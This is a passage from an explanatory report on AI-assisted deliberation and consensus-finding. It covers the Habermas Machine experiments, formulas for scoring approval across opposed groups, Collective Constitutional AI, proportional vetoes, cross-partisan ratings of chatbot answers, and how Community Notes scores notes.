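The opinions that lost to the 2022 model's statements were easy to beat, because nobody had written them to win over the rest of the group. For a harder test, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups and made one randomly chosen member of each group the mediator. The mediators were trained to write group statements and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay when the group preferred their statements. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine.

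Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated them higher for quality. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes.

The margin is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants with brief training. The experiment also left out the critique round, so it compared only first drafts, and the mediators could not revise theirs after hearing the members' objections. It does not show how an experienced mediator with time to revise would have done.

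The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105, so length could also have helped the machine. Length did affect the ratings and rankings, but members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for it.

A panel of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions judged the statements on nine qualities. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. They found no statistically significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's opening summary lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, but the panel's answers support that only in the narrower sense that the machine's statements seemed less influenced by the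 writer's own opinion.

### What the critiques added

The main experiments involved 1,692 people in 349 groups, split into three cohorts. In their final choice, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 68%, 64% and 66% of cases. This preference might have had little to do with the critiques' content, because the revised statement came later and people tend to value a result more after working for it.

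In another experiment, with 245 new people in 50 groups, Tessler and colleagues tested whether the critiques improved the statements. Everyone wrote critiques, but only one of two versions of the machine saw them before writing new statements. Members gave higher rankings to the statements from that version, even after the researchers adjusted for length. The machine was therefore using the objections, and a group that only approved or rejected the first draft would have ended up with a less popular text.

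### Whether members changed their minds

Members can endorse a shared text without changing their positions on the question, so the researchers measured positions separately. Before and after the whole session, they asked members how far they agreed with a plain claim, such as "Taxes are too high". They defined group agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side. In a group of five, a 3–2 split scores 20 points, a 4–1 split scores 60 and unanimity scores 100.

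Group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three cohorts, or about eight points on average. When one member of a five-person group moves from the minority to the majority, the score rises by 40 points, so the average gain equals roughly one such move for every five questions discussed. In the first cohort, the share of discussions that ended with every member on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, and the other two cohorts changed similarly.

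The members' own reports also suggest limited movement. In 60.3% of cases they said their view had not changed, and in 30.1% they said it had moved closer to the group's. Yet in 66.6% of cases they chose the final group statement over their own original text as the best expression of their current view. Many people evidently preferred the group's wording without changing their position, perhaps because the statement was better written or covered points they had left out.

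To test whether reading other people's views was enough to cause the movement, a further 372 people in 75 groups wrote opinions and then rated one another's, with no group statement. Their agreement fell by an estimated half a point, well within what chance could produce. The difference between these groups and the mediated ones was statistically significant.

The groups without a mediator also skipped the critique round, which weakens that comparison. Their members wrote less, and some of the movement in the mediated groups may have come from having to explain an objection. One exploratory result counts against that explanation. In the human-mediator experiment, which also had no critiques, positions converged by a similar amount in rounds where the human's statement beat the machine's. A good group statement may therefore be enough to produce the effect, whether a person or a machine writes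 it. The second survey came at the end of a session of about an hour, so it doesn't show whether the new positions lasted.

### Majority and minority

A statement that pleases four members but leaves out the fifth's view can still get a high average rating. To check how much the machine's statements reflected each side's opinions, Tessler and colleagues used a sentence encoder, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, they drew a line between the lists for a plain "no" and a plain "yes", and measured where every opinion and statement fell along it. The measure is rough. Its correlation with members' reported positions was 0.64, so it accounts for about 41% of their variation.

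They then worked out how heavily each statement drew on majority and minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, exactly in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised ones. On a scale from 0 ("no") to 1 ("yes"), if the majority's opinions averaged 0.8 and the minority's 0.2, the initial statement would fall at about 0.63 and the revised one at about 0.58. Minorities' weight probably rose because the initial statements were closer to the majority's views, so minorities had more to object to and their critiques moved the revised statements towards their own views.

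While the text moved towards the minority, the members moved, on balance, towards the majority. About 77% of the discussions began with some disagreement. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority side in 20% to 26%. Dissenters may give way more easily on the main question when the statement includes a concern they care about. The study did not test this directly, but it found that the more strongly members endorsed the final statement, the more closely their later positions followed what the others had thought at the start.

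The researchers also checked whether members had moved towards the majority just because more of the statements they read leaned that way, and found no statistically significant link. This is some reassurance about the machine's influence, but they measured only which side each statement leaned towards. They would have missed a statement that took a middle position but gave one side better arguments.

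### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online platform, which does not provide a representative sample of the country. In April and May 2023, the team worked with the Sortition Foundation, which recruits members for citizens' assemblies, to bring together 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and used the same procedure in small groups. They heard no expert testimony, which a full citizens' assembly would normally include.

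Endorsement was about as high as in the earlier experiments, and agreement within groups rose again. Because every group discussed the same nine questions, the researchers could also look for movement across the whole assembly. They found some evidence of it on five questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
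| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence of a shift is good on prisons and asylum and weaker on the other three. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and testing nine questions gives a fair chance of finding at least one apparent shift by luck. Positions on Brexit did not move. Opposition to free universal childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant.

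People can also move in a shared direction without reaching agreement. Support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose by 12 points to 51%, but about half of the assembly still did not support it. Deciding asylum policy would have required a vote even after the deliberation.

The assembly also had no comparison group that considered the same questions without the machine, and some people might have changed their answers even without it, after an hour of thinking and writing. Tessler and colleagues checked whether a slant in the machine's statements had caused the shifts, and again found no statistically significant link between the side that statements leaned towards and the direction in which groups moved.

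### Limits of the design

The machine does not check facts. If the members share a false belief about how many asylum seekers arrive each year, the statement may repeat it, and unlike a debate, the procedure has no opponent whose job is to object. The machine also cannot moderate a discussion or keep it on topic. Tessler and colleagues recommend using it as one part of a larger process with carefully chosen participants, and point to expert testimony as a safeguard that other deliberative processes use.

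The questions were milder than some real political disputes. Chinchilla generated 10,000 of them from 175 that the researchers had written, and the team kept about 5,500 after checking for safety, clarity and the potential to bring out different views. It was reasonable to protect participants by removing the questions most likely to provoke offensive comments, but this may also have removed some of the disputes that are hardest to mediate. The results also had no practical consequences, and people who know that a statement will become policy have more reason to hold out or exaggerate their opinions.

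All participants lived in the United Kingdom. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes all 5,734 as a representative sample, but the researchers recruited only the 200 assembly members to be representative. Willingness to take part may be another source of bias. Sharoff reports a study of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI in general. A group that agrees to AI mediation may therefore lack some of the people it most needs to include.

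The groups had at most five members. A newer model could read a thousand opinions at once, but the team warns that seeking endorsement from that many people might produce short, bland statements. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* proposes working in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then look for agreement within ten clusters of ten tables each, and finally across the clusters. Residents could inspect the statement at every level. The proposal still needs testing, and minority views could be lost at each layer.

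Spang and Coeckelbergh, in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, object to giving members equal votes when some may have much more to gain or lose than others. On free childcare, for example, a parent who cannot afford to work gets the same vote as someone with no children. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, takes up a dispute about what idea of deliberation the design contains, given that its participants never address one another.

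### Rebuilt versions and related experiments since 2024

Work from 2025 and 2026 has tested parts of the approach and related uses of AI in groups, but none of it is a replication of the 2024 results with new participants. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) rebuilt the procedure around Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and varied the number of candidates from 1 to 50. It scored the statements by egalitarian perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, focusing on the group member the text serves worst. Lower scores are better. The rebuilt machine scored 15.54 with one candidate, 15.55 with fifty, and between 17 and 20 at every size in between. A simpler method, which generates several statements and keeps the one that scores best, did better at every size.

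This casts some doubt on whether a larger simulated election gives a better statement. But no people rated the statements, and people may not endorse a text just because a language model assigns it high probability. Replacing the participants with models would be even riskier. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that groups of language models replaying human discussions overstated how much the people agreed. A developer who tested a consensus-writing system on simulated citizens could therefore expect it to look more successful than it would with real ones.

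Other experiments have used AI to guide live conversations rather than draft statements. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), groups made decisions with an AI facilitator, a human one or none. On a five-point scale, participants rated the AI facilitators 0.41 points higher than the human ones at drawing out information and 0.59 points higher at summarising. They did not feel that they had contributed more or had more influence on the decision. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) compared AI facilitators with no facilitator in discussions about dividing money among charities. The discussions lasted at most five minutes, which the researchers think left little room for a facilitator to improve consensus.

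Governments mostly use AI for other parts of public consultation. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) covers projects in 22 democratic countries and finds that the most common uses are analysing large numbers of comments, answering citizens' questions and translating. In Cambridge in 2024, an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse responses to a consultation. These tools help officials understand what people have written without requiring those people to endorse a common text.

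Google DeepMind published its questions and participants' responses, so outside researchers can study the machine's results. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) used the assembly data to compare ways of picking a few existing opinions to represent a whole group. The researchers had to leave out a bridging method and a measure of consensus because both require participants' political leanings, which the public data do not include. Outsiders can therefore check whether the five people in a group endorsed a statement, but not whether both Labour and Conservative voters did.

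## Scoring approval across opposed groups

To reward statements that both sides approve of, a developer needs a way to sort people into groups and a formula that combines the groups' approval into a score. Several formulas are in use, and they can give the highest score to different statements based on the same votes.

Suppose 60% of the voters on a policy belong to group A and 40% to group B. They vote on three statements, P, Q and R, and each voter either approves of a statement or doesn't. The table gives the share of each group that approves, followed by four numbers a developer could calculate from those shares.

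| Statement | Group A | Group B | Weighted mean | Product | Minimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.30 | **0.69** | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Q | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.67 | **0.41** | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| R | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | **0.60** | **0** |

### Three winners from one set of votes

The weighted mean multiplies each group's approval by the group's share of the voters and adds the results. For P, this is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.69, which is the share of all voters who approve. P wins, although 70% of group B reject it. The result also depends on who votes. If the groups were the same size, Q would win with 0.65 to P's 0.625, and P wins only when group A has more than about 56% of the voters. Rewarding the mean therefore brings back the problem of the 60 judges against 40.

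The minimum is a statement's approval in the group that likes it least. R wins with 0.60. More support in other groups does not raise the score, so R would still score 0.60 if everyone in group A approved of it.

Multiplying the two groups' approval makes Q the winner, with a score of 0.41. The product depends on the proportional change in each group's approval. Going from R to Q raises approval in group A by 25% and lowers it in group B by about 8%, so the product rises. Going from Q to P raises approval in A by about 27% but lowers it in B by 45%, so the product falls.

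*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes another objective, maximum equal approval. It first discards any statement if another has higher approval in one group and at least equal approval in the other. The remaining statements form the Pareto frontier, and the winner is the one with the smallest gap in approval between the groups. P, Q and R are all on the frontier, since replacing any of them with another lowers approval in one group, and R wins with a gap of zero. Without the discarding step, a statement that only 10% of each group approved of would tie with R.

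Maximum equal approval and the minimum give the same result here, and Stray and colleagues explain why they usually should. Suppose writers can adjust a text in small steps, so that the frontier has no breaks, and each side has some text that it likes better than the other side does. Exactly one point on the frontier then has equal approval, and that point also has the highest minimum. A short list of texts may not include that point. If the only choices are X, with approval of 0.90 in A and 0.55 in B, and Y, with 0.54 and 0.60, then X has the higher minimum but Y has the smaller gap. Choosing Y over X would lower approval in A by 36 points and raise it in B by only five.

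### What the formulas assume

The weighted mean gives every voter the same weight, while the other formulas give every group the same weight. Under those formulas, a member of group B counts one and a half times as much as a member of group A. If B made up only 5% of the voters, each of its members would count 19 times as much as a member of A.

Stray and colleagues defend equal weight partly by appealing to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people should choose principles of justice without knowing their own position in society. Somebody who didn't know which side they would be on would have no reason to favour either. But if they knew that group A was larger, they could calculate a 69% chance of approving of P and a 60% chance of approving of R, and might reasonably choose P. Rawls thought people in this position should guard against the worst outcome, which supports using the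 minimum, but that is a further assumption. Stray and colleagues also defend equal weight on practical grounds, because they want both sides to keep trusting the same source of information, and a group that always loses has little reason to do so, however small it is.

They also consider the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's objection that formal equality between unequal parties reproduces the status quo. They reply that the less powerful side is often the smaller one, which gains from equal weight, and that people often dispute which side has more power. The first reply doesn't apply when the weaker side is also the larger one. They accept that unequal weights may sometimes be right.

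All these formulas also compare votes from different people, who may mean different things by approval. Suppose group A approves more sparingly, so that only half as many of its members approve of each statement. P now scores 0.475 in group A and 0.30 in group B, Q scores 0.375 and 0.55, and R scores 0.30 and 0.60. Q now has the highest mean instead of P and the highest minimum instead of R, while P and Q tie for the smallest gap. Only the product keeps the same winner, because halving every score in one group halves every product. A developer who suspects that one group marks down anything a machine writes has a reason to prefer the product, but it protects against this only if the group lowers its scores proportionally. If group A took the same fixed amount off every score, the product's winner could change too.

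Averaging ratings can also give a sharply divided group the same approval score as a mostly indifferent one. Stray and colleagues convert five possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", into 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and then average them. A group scores 0.60 if 60% of its members strongly agree with a text and 40% strongly disagree, but also if 60% neither agree nor disagree and 40% agree.

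### The product and the minimum in use

Developers have used the product to choose rules for a language model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 people, a sample that matched US adults in age, gender, income and geography, how an AI chatbot should behave. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, 275 remained.

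Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map, with those who vote alike close together, and divides the map into clusters. Here it found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. For each statement, Huang and colleagues estimated the probability that a random member of each cluster would agree, then multiplied the two probabilities. They chose this score, which they call group-aware consensus, to guard against a "tyranny of the majority".

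The scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70, and the researchers kept statements above about 0.72. They chose that cut-off to get 95 separate ideas, the same number as in the rules Anthropic already used for its Claude models. With two groups, a score of 0.72 requires at least 72% approval in each group, or about 85% in each if their approval is equal. P, Q and R would all fail. If the clustering had found a third group that also approved at 85%, the score would have dropped to 0.61, so the same cut-off becomes stricter as the number of groups grows.

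The researchers turned the chosen statements into a "constitution", a written list of principles, and trained a model to prefer replies that fit those principles. They trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's own principles. The two performed about equally on tests of language and mathematics. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes and more often declined to give political opinions.

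The experiment shows that a bridging objective can supply a model's rules without harming its abilities. It is weaker evidence that the objective can settle disputes, since participants mostly agreed from the start. The product also scored only the principles, not the model's replies. Both groups may like the principle "AI should be respectful" and still disagree about which of two replies is more respectful. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its principles.

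In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) developed guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. They asked 250 to 300 Americans open questions about each subject and had them vote on some of one another's answers, then used a model to predict the votes they did not cast. The researchers calculated each answer's approval within groups by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. They selected the answers whose lowest approval in any group was highest, a measure they call max-min bridging agreement. GPT-4 drafted clauses from these answers, and the researchers revised the draft using comments from experts and another sample of the public. Each policy took about two weeks and cost about $10,000.

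About 1,000 people then voted on each finished policy.

| Policy | Overall support | Lowest support in any group |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% |
| Vaccines | 78% | 72% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% |

Eighty-seven percent of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported the vaccine policy, which is a good result on a subject the researchers chose because it divides Americans. The lowest figures are also rough, because some of the 19 groups had little more than 100 people, and a percentage from a sample that small can easily be off by four or five points. The lowest of the 19 percentages tends to come from a group whose sample happened to understate support, so the true minimum is probably a little higher.

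Konya and colleagues criticise the minimum themselves, because it takes no account of group size and lets the least agreeable group decide everything. They suggest a more general formula, a weighted average in which group j, with approval aⱼ and a share sⱼ of the population, has the weight

wⱼ = sⱼ^β × e^(−α(aⱼ − b))

where b is the lowest approval in any group. When α is 0 and β is 1, this gives the ordinary weighted mean. As α grows, groups that approve more than the least satisfied one lose weight, and the score approaches the minimum. (The welfare formula in Google DeepMind's 2022 system covers a similar range for individuals.) In the example, with β at 1, P wins until α reaches about 0.2, Q wins from there to about 7.5, and R wins above that. Nothing in the votes tells a developer which value of α to use.

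### Who belongs to which group

The choice of groups can matter more than the choice of formula. Suppose the developer sorts the same voters by age instead, and every age group is 60% group A and 40% group B. P now has 69% approval in every age group, Q has 67% and R has 60%. P is the only statement left on the frontier. It has the highest mean, product and minimum, so every formula picks it, even though 70% of group B still reject it.

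Demographic groups carry this risk. Between 19% and 25% of the final voters did not support Konya and colleagues' policies. If those people share an outlook that cuts across age, religion and party, such as distrust of AI, the lowest level of support among the demographic groups would not reveal it. The researchers' sample was more excited about AI than the US public. But a developer can define demographic groups before anyone votes, and outsiders can check them. Demographic groups also show whether a policy has less support among, say, Black Americans, which matters whether or not that group votes as a bloc.

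Grouping people by their votes, as Polis does, can reveal a division that nobody thought to ask about. Community Notes also infers viewpoints from past ratings, but with a different calculation. Groups inferred this way depend on which statements people voted on. If most of the statements are about a chatbot's manners, the groups will separate people who like formality from people who don't, and approval from both groups will reveal little about a dispute over executions.

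For each issue, Stray and colleagues sorted participants by their answers to one survey question that captures the main disagreement, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. This fits the dispute better than sorting by party does. In their data, positions on the death penalty and on labor unions were only weakly connected with the main divide between liberals and conservatives. Each participant gave a position on four issues, and most took the liberal side on some and the conservative side on others. A score that relied on approval from both Democrats and Republicans could therefore miss the division over the death penalty.

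If a question about the death penalty allows only two answers, a person who would execute only terrorists has to join one side or the other. Stray and colleagues accept that many issues have more than two sides and that people may dispute which positions should count as sides. They suggest a rule from research on fair representation. If the developer wants k positions to represent n people, any group of at least n/k people with similar enough views should get a position. With 1,000 people and four positions, a like-minded group needs at least 250 members to be guaranteed a position. The quality of the group's arguments does not affect this guarantee.

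### Ranked votes and vetoes

A developer can avoid comparing how strongly different people approve of statements by asking them only to rank the statements. The Habermas Machine does this when it uses the Schulze method to choose among its drafts. For each pair of statements, the method counts how many voters rank each above the other. A statement that beats every other one wins. Sometimes no statement does, because majorities prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P. The method then compares chains of victories from one statement to another, measuring each chain's strength by its narrowest victory.

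A language model may write several candidate statements that say nearly the same thing, and a poor voting rule would penalise them for it. Suppose 60 out of 100 voters prefer a compromise and 40 prefer a one-sided statement. The model has drafted the compromise in two wordings, and each is the first choice of 30 voters. If the statement with the most first choices wins, the one-sided statement wins with 40, although 60 voters rank both wordings of the compromise above it. Under the Schulze method, each wording beats the one-sided statement by 60 to 40, so one of the compromise wordings wins. Huang and colleagues addressed a related problem by merging similar statements by hand, so that no idea would gain weight in training just because several people had proposed it.

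But ranking doesn't protect a minority. If everyone in group A ranks the three statements P, Q, R and everyone in group B ranks them R, Q, P, then P beats both others by 60 to 40 and wins. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object to the Habermas Machine's voting rule for this reason in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. The machine's developers found that minority opinions influenced the statements, but that was an average over their experiments and doesn't guarantee anything to a particular minority.

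Chooi and colleagues would give every group of voters veto power in proportion to its size, an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group with a share t of the voters can block a statement if all its members rank more than a share 1 − t of the alternatives above it. For example, 30% of the voters can block a statement if they all rank more than 70% of the alternatives above it. The statements that no group can block form the proportional veto core.

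In the example, group B has 40% of the voters, so it can block P only if it prefers more than 60% of the statements to P. It prefers Q and R, two thirds of the statements, so it blocks P. Group A has 60% of the voters and needs to prefer more than 40% of the statements to R to block it. It prefers P and Q, so it blocks R. Neither group can block Q, because each prefers only one of the three statements to it. Q is therefore the only statement in the core and wins, although no voter reported how strongly they approve of it.

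A language model can write a practically endless number of statements, so Chooi and colleagues measure the size of a set of statements by the probability that the model would write one of them. Suppose a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and an insult to some minority 1% of the time. Under the Schulze method, the insult wins if a slim majority prefers it and voters regard the neutral summaries as interchangeable. With proportional vetoes, any group with more than 1% of the voters can block the insult.

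The same feature makes the outcome depend on how often the model writes each statement. If the model wrote P 70% of the time and Q and R 15% each, group B would prefer only 30% of the model's output to P and could no longer block P. Group A could now block Q as well as R, leaving P as the only statement in the core. A minority's veto therefore depends on how often the model writes the alternatives that the minority prefers. Chooi and colleagues say the source of statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters, and suggest that a model could write each statement from the viewpoint of a randomly chosen voter.

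With an endless supply of statements, the core may also be empty, since there might always be another statement that everybody prefers. Chooi and colleagues solve this by adding a small allowance, ε, so that a group needs more than 1 − t + ε of the alternatives to block a statement. At least a share ε of what the model writes is then safe from any veto. To find such a statement, they draw many statements, then repeatedly pick a voter at random and remove the statement that voter likes least, until one remains.

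The number of draws Chooi and colleagues need grows roughly with 1/ε² and does not depend on population size. For an allowance (ε) of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 10,800 statements and almost as many choices by voters. About 30 draws would be enough to contain an acceptable statement with the same confidence, but most of the draws are needed to identify it. They prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. People cannot read thousands of statements to find their least favourite, so in practice a model would have to predict most of the choices.

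Their experiments suggest that far fewer statements may be enough. For each of six topics, a language model played 100 invented people, writing one statement and ranking all 100 statements as each person. The selection methods saw only 20 statements and 20 voters. The researchers then calculated the smallest allowance at which the chosen statement would survive every veto by the full 100, so a lower number is better. These are the averages for abortion, with a mixed population and with conservative voters only.

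| How the statement was chosen | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional vetoes | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Written by GPT, knowing only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Written by GPT from the 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| Written by GPT from the statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| Written by GPT from descriptions of the voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Picked at random | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

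The veto method should do well on a test of resistance to vetoes. With the mixed voters, the Schulze method scored 0.0108, many times worse than the veto method, but the difference is about one percentage point of allowance, and it was smaller on the other topics. Choosing the statement with the most first choices scored 0.0865, worse than picking at random. On this evidence, the Schulze method rarely overrides a minority badly, and the case for replacing it depends on wanting a guarantee against the rare cases when it does.

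The last column is more worrying for anyone who would just ask a chatbot for a fair compromise. When all the simulated voters were conservative, three of the four kinds of GPT statement on abortion did worse than a random choice. Information about the voters helped, but only a selection rule that used their rankings kept the number in that column near zero. A language model played all the voters, and such simulations have overstated agreement among real people, so the experiment needs repeating with human participants.

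### Approval of AI answers on 20 US issues

In their PARETO study, from May 2026, Stray and colleagues used real participants to find out how much approval an AI answer can get from both sides of a dispute. The study covers 20 US policy issues, including abortion, gun control, mass deportation and the death penalty. For each issue they collected ten questions, nearly all from lightly edited Reddit posts, which ranged from neutral to strongly slanted towards one side. Each question received eight answers of up to about 150 words, making 1,600 answers in total. Five of the eight were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer in favour of the policy, one against it and a balanced one, which gave both arguments at equal length between a short introduction and a closing remark on the trade-offs.

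The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response" and "I can trust this AI", which produced 208,152 ratings. The table gives average approval on the scale from 0 to 1, and the number of issues on which each type of answer reached the observed frontier or was the point of maximum equal approval.

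| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |

Grok's default answers show why equal approval is not enough. The two sides rated them almost equally, but on 19 of the 20 issues some other type of answer did better with one side and no worse with the other. GPT's default answers were often on the frontier but had the widest gap between the sides. The balanced answer did well on both counts, and on these averages it also had the highest minimum, the highest product and, if both sides get equal weight, the highest mean. The formulas conflict over P, Q and R because none of those statements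 is best overall, but when one kind of text does well with everyone, a developer can use any of the formulas.

On average, people rated balanced answers only slightly lower than answers that argued their own side. Conservatives gave the one-sided answers 0.74 and the balanced ones 0.68, and liberals gave them 0.75 and 0.69, a drop of about 8% for each group. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving police funds to social services. Ratings of fairness fell by 2% at most, so people evidently regarded the balanced answers as fair even when they preferred answers that argued their own side.

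Stray and colleagues infer that people with firm views might accept a balanced model. The ratings support this only indirectly, since each participant saw one answer per issue and never had to choose between a balanced model and one that agreed with them. Approval was mild. On a scale where 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree", every issue had some type of answer that averaged above 0.60 with both sides, but averages above 0.70 were rare. Fewer than 200 people rated each type of answer on each issue, so some of the close results could have gone the other way. A few participants rejected the balanced format, including one who wrote that school vouchers had no second side to consider. Even a two-sided summary that both sides approve of may not answer the question.

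Liberals approved of the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama more than conservatives did, with the largest difference for GPT. On school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech, however, most of the default answers got higher approval from conservatives. Grok's average gap was small, but liberals approved of its answers on abortion and universal basic income much more than conservatives did, and conservatives strongly preferred its answers on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Answers to slanted questions also received lower approval than answers to neutral ones, so a test that used only neutral survey questions would have produced higher approval than the models received here.

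## How Community Notes finds agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes places each rater on a continuous scale of viewpoints instead of sorting raters into groups before scoring a text. It scores the text by the approval that the raters' viewpoints cannot explain.

### From a proposal to a displayed note

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot on Twitter (now X). Members write notes of up to 280 characters, plus links to sources, to add context to posts they consider misleading. Users can apply to join if their account is at least six months old, has a verified phone number and has no recent violations of X's rules. New members can only rate notes. According to *Community Notes by X*, a forum post about the system, they can write their own once their ratings have matched the outcomes of at least five notes.

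Raters call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the program counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. They can also add tags, for example to mark a note as opinion or speculation. Members see proposed notes under a post, but everyone else sees a note only if it scores high enough for X to label it "helpful". X labels notes with very low scores "not helpful" and leaves the rest at "needs more ratings". X publishes the program, and releases the ratings after 48 hours, so outsiders can recompute the scores.

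Notes are supposed to correct or supplement claims without giving opinions. A note could correct a false figure for how much executions deter murder, but it shouldn't argue that a state must never execute a murderer. The record of Community Notes therefore mainly shows whether people with opposed views can approve of the same correction, which is probably easier than agreeing on a policy.

### The model and its five terms

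Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model, which predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater intercept. Generous raters have a high one and strict raters a low one.
- i_n is the note intercept, the approval a note receives beyond what the other terms predict. This number is the note's score.
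- f_u is the rater factor, which stands for the rater's viewpoint.
- f_n is the note factor, which stands for the viewpoint the note appeals to. If f_u and f_n have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating, and if the signs differ it lowers it.

In *What do I think about Community Notes?*, Vitalik Buterin (2023) calls the rater intercept "friendliness", the note intercept "helpfulness" and both factors "polarity".

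The program starts with only the ratings and no information about which raters are on the left or the right. It picks starting values for all the other numbers, compares the predicted ratings with the real ones, adjusts the numbers to reduce the squared errors, and repeats. Raters who often agree end up with similar factors, and raters who often disagree end up with opposite ones. On X, negative factors correspond fairly well to left-leaning raters and positive factors to right-leaning ones.

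Suppose this process has given 800 raters a factor of +1 and 200 a factor of −1, and that the overall mean and all the rater intercepts are zero. The raters assess two notes.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Found helpful by the 800 raters at +1 | 100% | 70% |
| Found helpful by the 200 raters at −1 | 20% | 70% |
| Plain average of all ratings | **0.84** | 0.70 |
| Note factor, no penalty | 0.40 | 0 |
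| Note intercept, no penalty | 0.60 | **0.70** |
| Note intercept, with penalty | 0.50 | **0.57** |

The plain average favours A because most raters are on the side that likes it. For A, the model has to fit a rating of 1.00 from raters at +1 and 0.20 from raters at −1. An intercept of 0.60 and a factor of 0.40 fit both ratings exactly, since 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00 and 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. For B, an intercept of 0.70 fits both groups with a factor of zero, so B now has the higher score.

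One can also picture this as a graph, with each rater's factor along the bottom and their rating up the side. The program draws the line that best fits the points. The line's slope is the note factor, and its height where the rater's factor is zero is the note intercept, the rating the model expects from somebody in the middle.

When the two groups are at +1 and −1, the unpenalised intercept is the mean of their approval rates, with each group counting equally whatever its size. High approval from one group can therefore make up for low approval from the other more than it could with the product or the minimum. A note with 100% approval on one side and 48% on the other would score higher than one with 73% on both. In a simulation with a simplified version of the program, Buterin found that polarising notes still scored lower than others with the same plain average. Notes that pleased one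 camp and left the other indifferent scored 0.30 on average, while notes that delighted one camp and annoyed the other scored 0.22.

X displays a note if its intercept is at least about 0.40. A and B pass in the table only because the example sets the mean and the rater intercepts to zero. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study of manipulation, puts each of these at about 0.17 for an average rater. Subtracting their sum, 0.34, from the unpenalised scores leaves A with 0.26 and B with 0.36, so X would display neither. In this simplified setting, the two sides' approval rates have to average about 74% for X to display a note.

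### What the penalty changes

The program does not look only for the smallest errors. It minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large numbers:

sum over all ratings of [(actual − predicted)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)]

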